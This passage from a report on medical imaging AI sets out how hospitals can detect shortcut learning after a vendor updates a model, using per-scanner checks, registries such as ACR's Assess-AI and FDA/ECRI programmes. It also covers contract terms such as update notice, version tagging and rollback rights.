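Evidence about effects on patients' health is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that, of the 1,357 devices FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025, only 34 were linked to a registered trial and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. In radiology, the field with most of the known image shortcuts, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. A hospital therefore usually has no trial result to compare with its own experience after an update. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared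 AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that missing public evidence does not prove that FDA is inactive.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated a model's training data or changed where it is used. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar answers. Comparing two patients who differ only in the marker would test whether the model relies on it, so this proposal comes closer to detecting shortcuts than the current rules do. However, a quarterly report could arrive three months after the update.

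### How many hospitals check models themselves

Surveys suggest that most American hospitals do some checking. The federal health-IT office, ASTP/ONC, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias). On each question, 15% to 21% of hospitals answered "don't know".

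Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports lower figures from an analysis of the 2023 survey. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias that way. The requirement to use local data probably explains part of the difference. These figures are also more relevant here, because a manufacturer's average cannot show how a model responds to one hospital's marker.

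Both analyses cover models that use health records, not imaging AI, and only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. The questions also did not distinguish a one-off accuracy test from a comparison of two versions, so a hospital could truthfully report that it monitors its models and still have no way of noticing the switch from Model A to Model B.

### New programmes for tracking performance

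In 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. It has since given a contract to ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI will help develop a way to evaluate devices over time in the hospitals that use them, and is looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has begun to receive them.

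The American College of Radiology (ACR) has run a registry called Assess-AI since November 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit the AI's results, the radiologist's report, data from the image header and the patient's demographics. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the registry calculates how often the AI's result agrees with that diagnosis. ACR's *About Assess-AI* lists the equipment manufacturer among the recorded data, and its *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes how sites link each scanner to a facility.

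ACR will also accredit radiology facilities that use AI, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the assessment will include local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring. The programme builds on a standard for imaging AI that ACR approved this year with a society for imaging informatics. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* reports that the standard covers everything from choosing a model to improving it in use.

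| Programme | What it collects | Model version | Scanner | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's adverse-event database | Deaths, injuries and malfunctions | Depends on the reporter | Depends on the reporter | Missing from all 943 AI reports |
| FDA's 2025 request for comment | Written advice, no device data | No | No | No |
| FDA's contract with ECRI | Performance over time, once the method exists | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
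| ECRI's reporting network | Incidents reported by clinicians and hospitals | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ACR's Assess-AI | AI results, radiology reports, header data, demographics | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| ACR's accreditation | Evidence of how a facility manages AI, including a list of its tools | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

The entry for Assess-AI's model version is unclear because ACR lists "software version" next to imaging equipment and protocols. The term could mean the scanner's software rather than the AI's.

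Suppose 50 hospitals of equal size use Model A, and ten of them replace it with Model C. Among diseased patients without the marker, sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% at those ten hospitals. A registry that pools all 50 hospitals without recording the model version would show a fall to 81%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a change in the patients.

Scanner data is just as useful. Suppose only one scanner prints the marker and does so on all its images, and 5% of patients have the disease. The table shows how often each model would agree with radiologists' reports if all the reports were correct.

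| | All scans | Scanner with the marker | Other scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 32% | 99% |
| Model C | 90% | 61% | 95% |

A hospital that compared only its overall agreement against a national benchmark would see nothing wrong, but checking agreement for each scanner would expose both updates at once. This works only if the disease is uncommon. If half the patients have it, as in the original 1,000 images, all three models would score 90% on every scanner, though sensitivity and specificity for each scanner would still reveal the shortcut.

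ACR designed the registry partly for this kind of tracing. In Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*, ACR's Allen describes how it could link a drop in performance to one portable X-ray machine after a software upgrade. But only four health systems were fully live when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* appeared, though dozens more were joining. Agreement with radiologists' reports also overstates the AI's accuracy if the radiologists see its answer before they write.

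In Europe, the changes to oversight are mainly legal. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use in 2026, with conditional authorisation and new monitoring duties. Harvey expects patients to benefit only if regulators enforce and fund the monitoring. To detect shortcuts, the monitoring would also have to include results for each model version and scanner.

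### Who has the access each check needs

Many of the checks in earlier sections need only a model's answers, but others need access that hospitals rarely have. "Embeddings" here means the deployed model's own representations, not those of a separate network that a hospital uses to monitor its scans. The last four columns describe what is usual for a commercial device.

| Access | Checks it allows | Hospital | Manufacturer | Independent assessor | Regulator |
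|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Reference panel; conflict cases; edited images; running two versions side by side | Yes for the current version, rarely for the old one | Yes | If the hospital or manufacturer agrees | Sees the manufacturer's results and can ask for more |
| Embeddings | CKA and Procrustes distance; probes for scanner or site; grouping images | Rarely | Yes | By agreement with the manufacturer | Rarely |
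| Weights | Gradient-based attribution maps; generators trained against the model; switching off components | Only for its own or openly published models | Yes, except for a supplier's closed foundation model | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training data | Counting diseased and healthy patients by scanner; repeating the fine-tuning | Only the data it supplied | Yes for its own fine-tuning data, rarely for a foundation model's | Rarely | Usually a summary |

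The checks in the first row provide the strongest evidence that an updated model relies on a shortcut. A hospital could run all of them if it had both versions of the model, a way to submit test images and someone to analyse the answers. It usually lacks the old version, which the manufacturer may have overwritten during the update.

Only the manufacturer can count patients by scanner when the data come from many hospitals. The count reveals little about how the model works, so a hospital can reasonably request it.

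Assess-AI receives a model's outputs for real patients, but it cannot add a marker to an image and rerun the model. ECRI's network depends on someone noticing a problem first. A testing laboratory with both versions of a model could run them on edited images for many hospitals, though it would need examples of each hospital's markers.

The usual division of work leaves nobody clearly responsible for testing which features a model relies on. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), which concerns generative AI, has developers track drift and system stability, while hospitals evaluate whether the system is safe in their workflow. A model can start relying on a new shortcut without either set of checks showing a problem, so the hospital and manufacturer need to agree in their contract who will test for new shortcuts.

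### What a hospital could ask for in a contract

The hospital first needs to know an update is coming, so it could ask for 30 days' written notice of any change to the weights, the image processing or the decision threshold, including changes by a foundation model's supplier. The notice should state how many diseased and healthy patients from each scanner are in the new training data. Thirty days is enough to rerun the reference panel and test the model on edited images, since both use archived scans.

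Every result should carry the model's version number, preferably in the file that goes to the image archive. Without it, a month's figures will mix results from two models if an update arrives partway through. The ICE Community, a site for medical-equipment professionals, similarly advises hospitals to keep an inventory of their AI tools and the version of each.

Before each update, the manufacturer should supply sensitivity and specificity for each scanner, with the number of patients used to calculate each figure. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose the data behind a device in something like a nutrition label, which would help a hospital judge whether the test patients resembled its own.

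During a trial period, the hospital can run the new version in shadow mode until it has results for about 20 diseased patients without a marker, which would take ten weeks in the earlier example. The contract could end the trial after a set number of such cases or at a maximum duration, whichever comes first.

The hospital should also be able to delay an update or return to the previous version. Many problems will not appear in the first month. In the earlier example, the new scanners exposed Model C's shortcut a year after the update, so a 30-day right to return to the previous version would have expired by then. A hospital could ask the manufacturer to keep the previous version ready to run for two years, or until the hospital has replaced the scanners it was using when the update was installed.

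The contract and the hospital's rules should name a person who can suspend the model, and a deputy for nights and weekends. Schabacker asked health systems, "Who has the authority?" Health Data Management distinguishes between the authority to override the device immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again. In the ASTP/ONC survey, 74% of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Shared responsibility may improve an evaluation, but it can slow an urgent decision if each group waits for another.

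Having a radiologist look at every image does not replace these terms. Schabacker pointed out that a brief glance cannot show how often reviewers catch serious errors, so a hospital that relies on human review has to audit that review.

### Manufacturers' likely objections

Cost is the most serious objection. A company with 500 customers could face 500 trials, each with its own schedule. It would also have to support several versions at once and keep issuing security fixes for the old ones. Delays can also harm patients, because an update may correct a fault that is causing missed diagnoses.

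These points are reasons to limit the terms but not to refuse them. The contract can exempt urgent security fixes if the manufacturer reruns the reference panel and shows that the model's answers are unchanged. It can also shorten the trial for an update that corrects a known danger. Hospitals with the same scanners could share one trial, and each would then need to test only its own markers and working habits.

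Manufacturers may also object that the checks would expose trade secrets. This objection is reasonable for weights and training images, but much weaker for version numbers, results by scanner and the old version's answers, none of which reveal how the company built its model. A competitor could try to train a copy of the model on a large number of its answers, but a contract can forbid that, and answers to a panel of 1,000 images would be of limited use. If a dispute requires the weights, an independent assessor can examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

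Test data can leak whichever side supplies it. If a manufacturer gives its test images to hospitals, the images may end up in training data. If a hospital sends its conflict cases to the manufacturer, developers may tune the next version to pass them. The simplest solution is for the hospital to keep its images, run the model on its own computers and report only whether the update passed.

A manufacturer that learns only that its model failed cannot easily fix the fault. The hospital could name the feature and share a few examples, then retire those examples from its panel. Developers can also obtain performance reports from the Assess-AI registry, according to ACR (2024). These reports would help them find a scanner on which the model performs poorly without seeing any hospital's private test cases.

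### Small hospitals

Most of these terms depend on a hospital having a data analyst and some power to negotiate, which many hospitals lack. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in their health records, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems, according to ASTP/ONC. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that this gap could deepen inequities in care. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with higher operating margins, and those in larger systems, were also more likely to test models on their own data.

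A small hospital also has too few patients for some tests. With 2,000 scans a year and the same disease rate as before, it would see about ten diseased patients without a marker a year, so finding 20 would take two years. Edited images are a better choice because they can be made from scans of healthy patients without a marker. These would make up about 85% of the hospital's scans, so it could find the 400 needed for that test among about 470 archived scans. The manufacturer or a testing laboratory could add the hospital's own marker to the images and do the analysis.

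Joining a registry costs less than building a monitoring system. Assess-AI's fees start at $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations, plus a one-off $500 registration fee. The largest organisations pay $12,500. Staff time may well cost a small hospital more than the fee. The registry can compare the hospital with similar facilities, but a marker found only at that hospital will not appear in their results.

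Small hospitals should be especially careful about accepting a version fine-tuned on their own data, because they have the fewest conflict cases to test it on. The version the manufacturer sends to every customer will often be safer, provided a larger hospital with similar scanners has already tried it. Schabacker likewise advises buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those settings are comparable. A small hospital can wait for the larger hospital's results if its contract lets it delay updates.

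A hospital that cannot negotiate all the contract terms it wants can manage with three: notice of every update, a version number on every result, and the right to return to an earlier version. It also needs someone on duty who knows how to switch the model off, but that person need not be an analyst.
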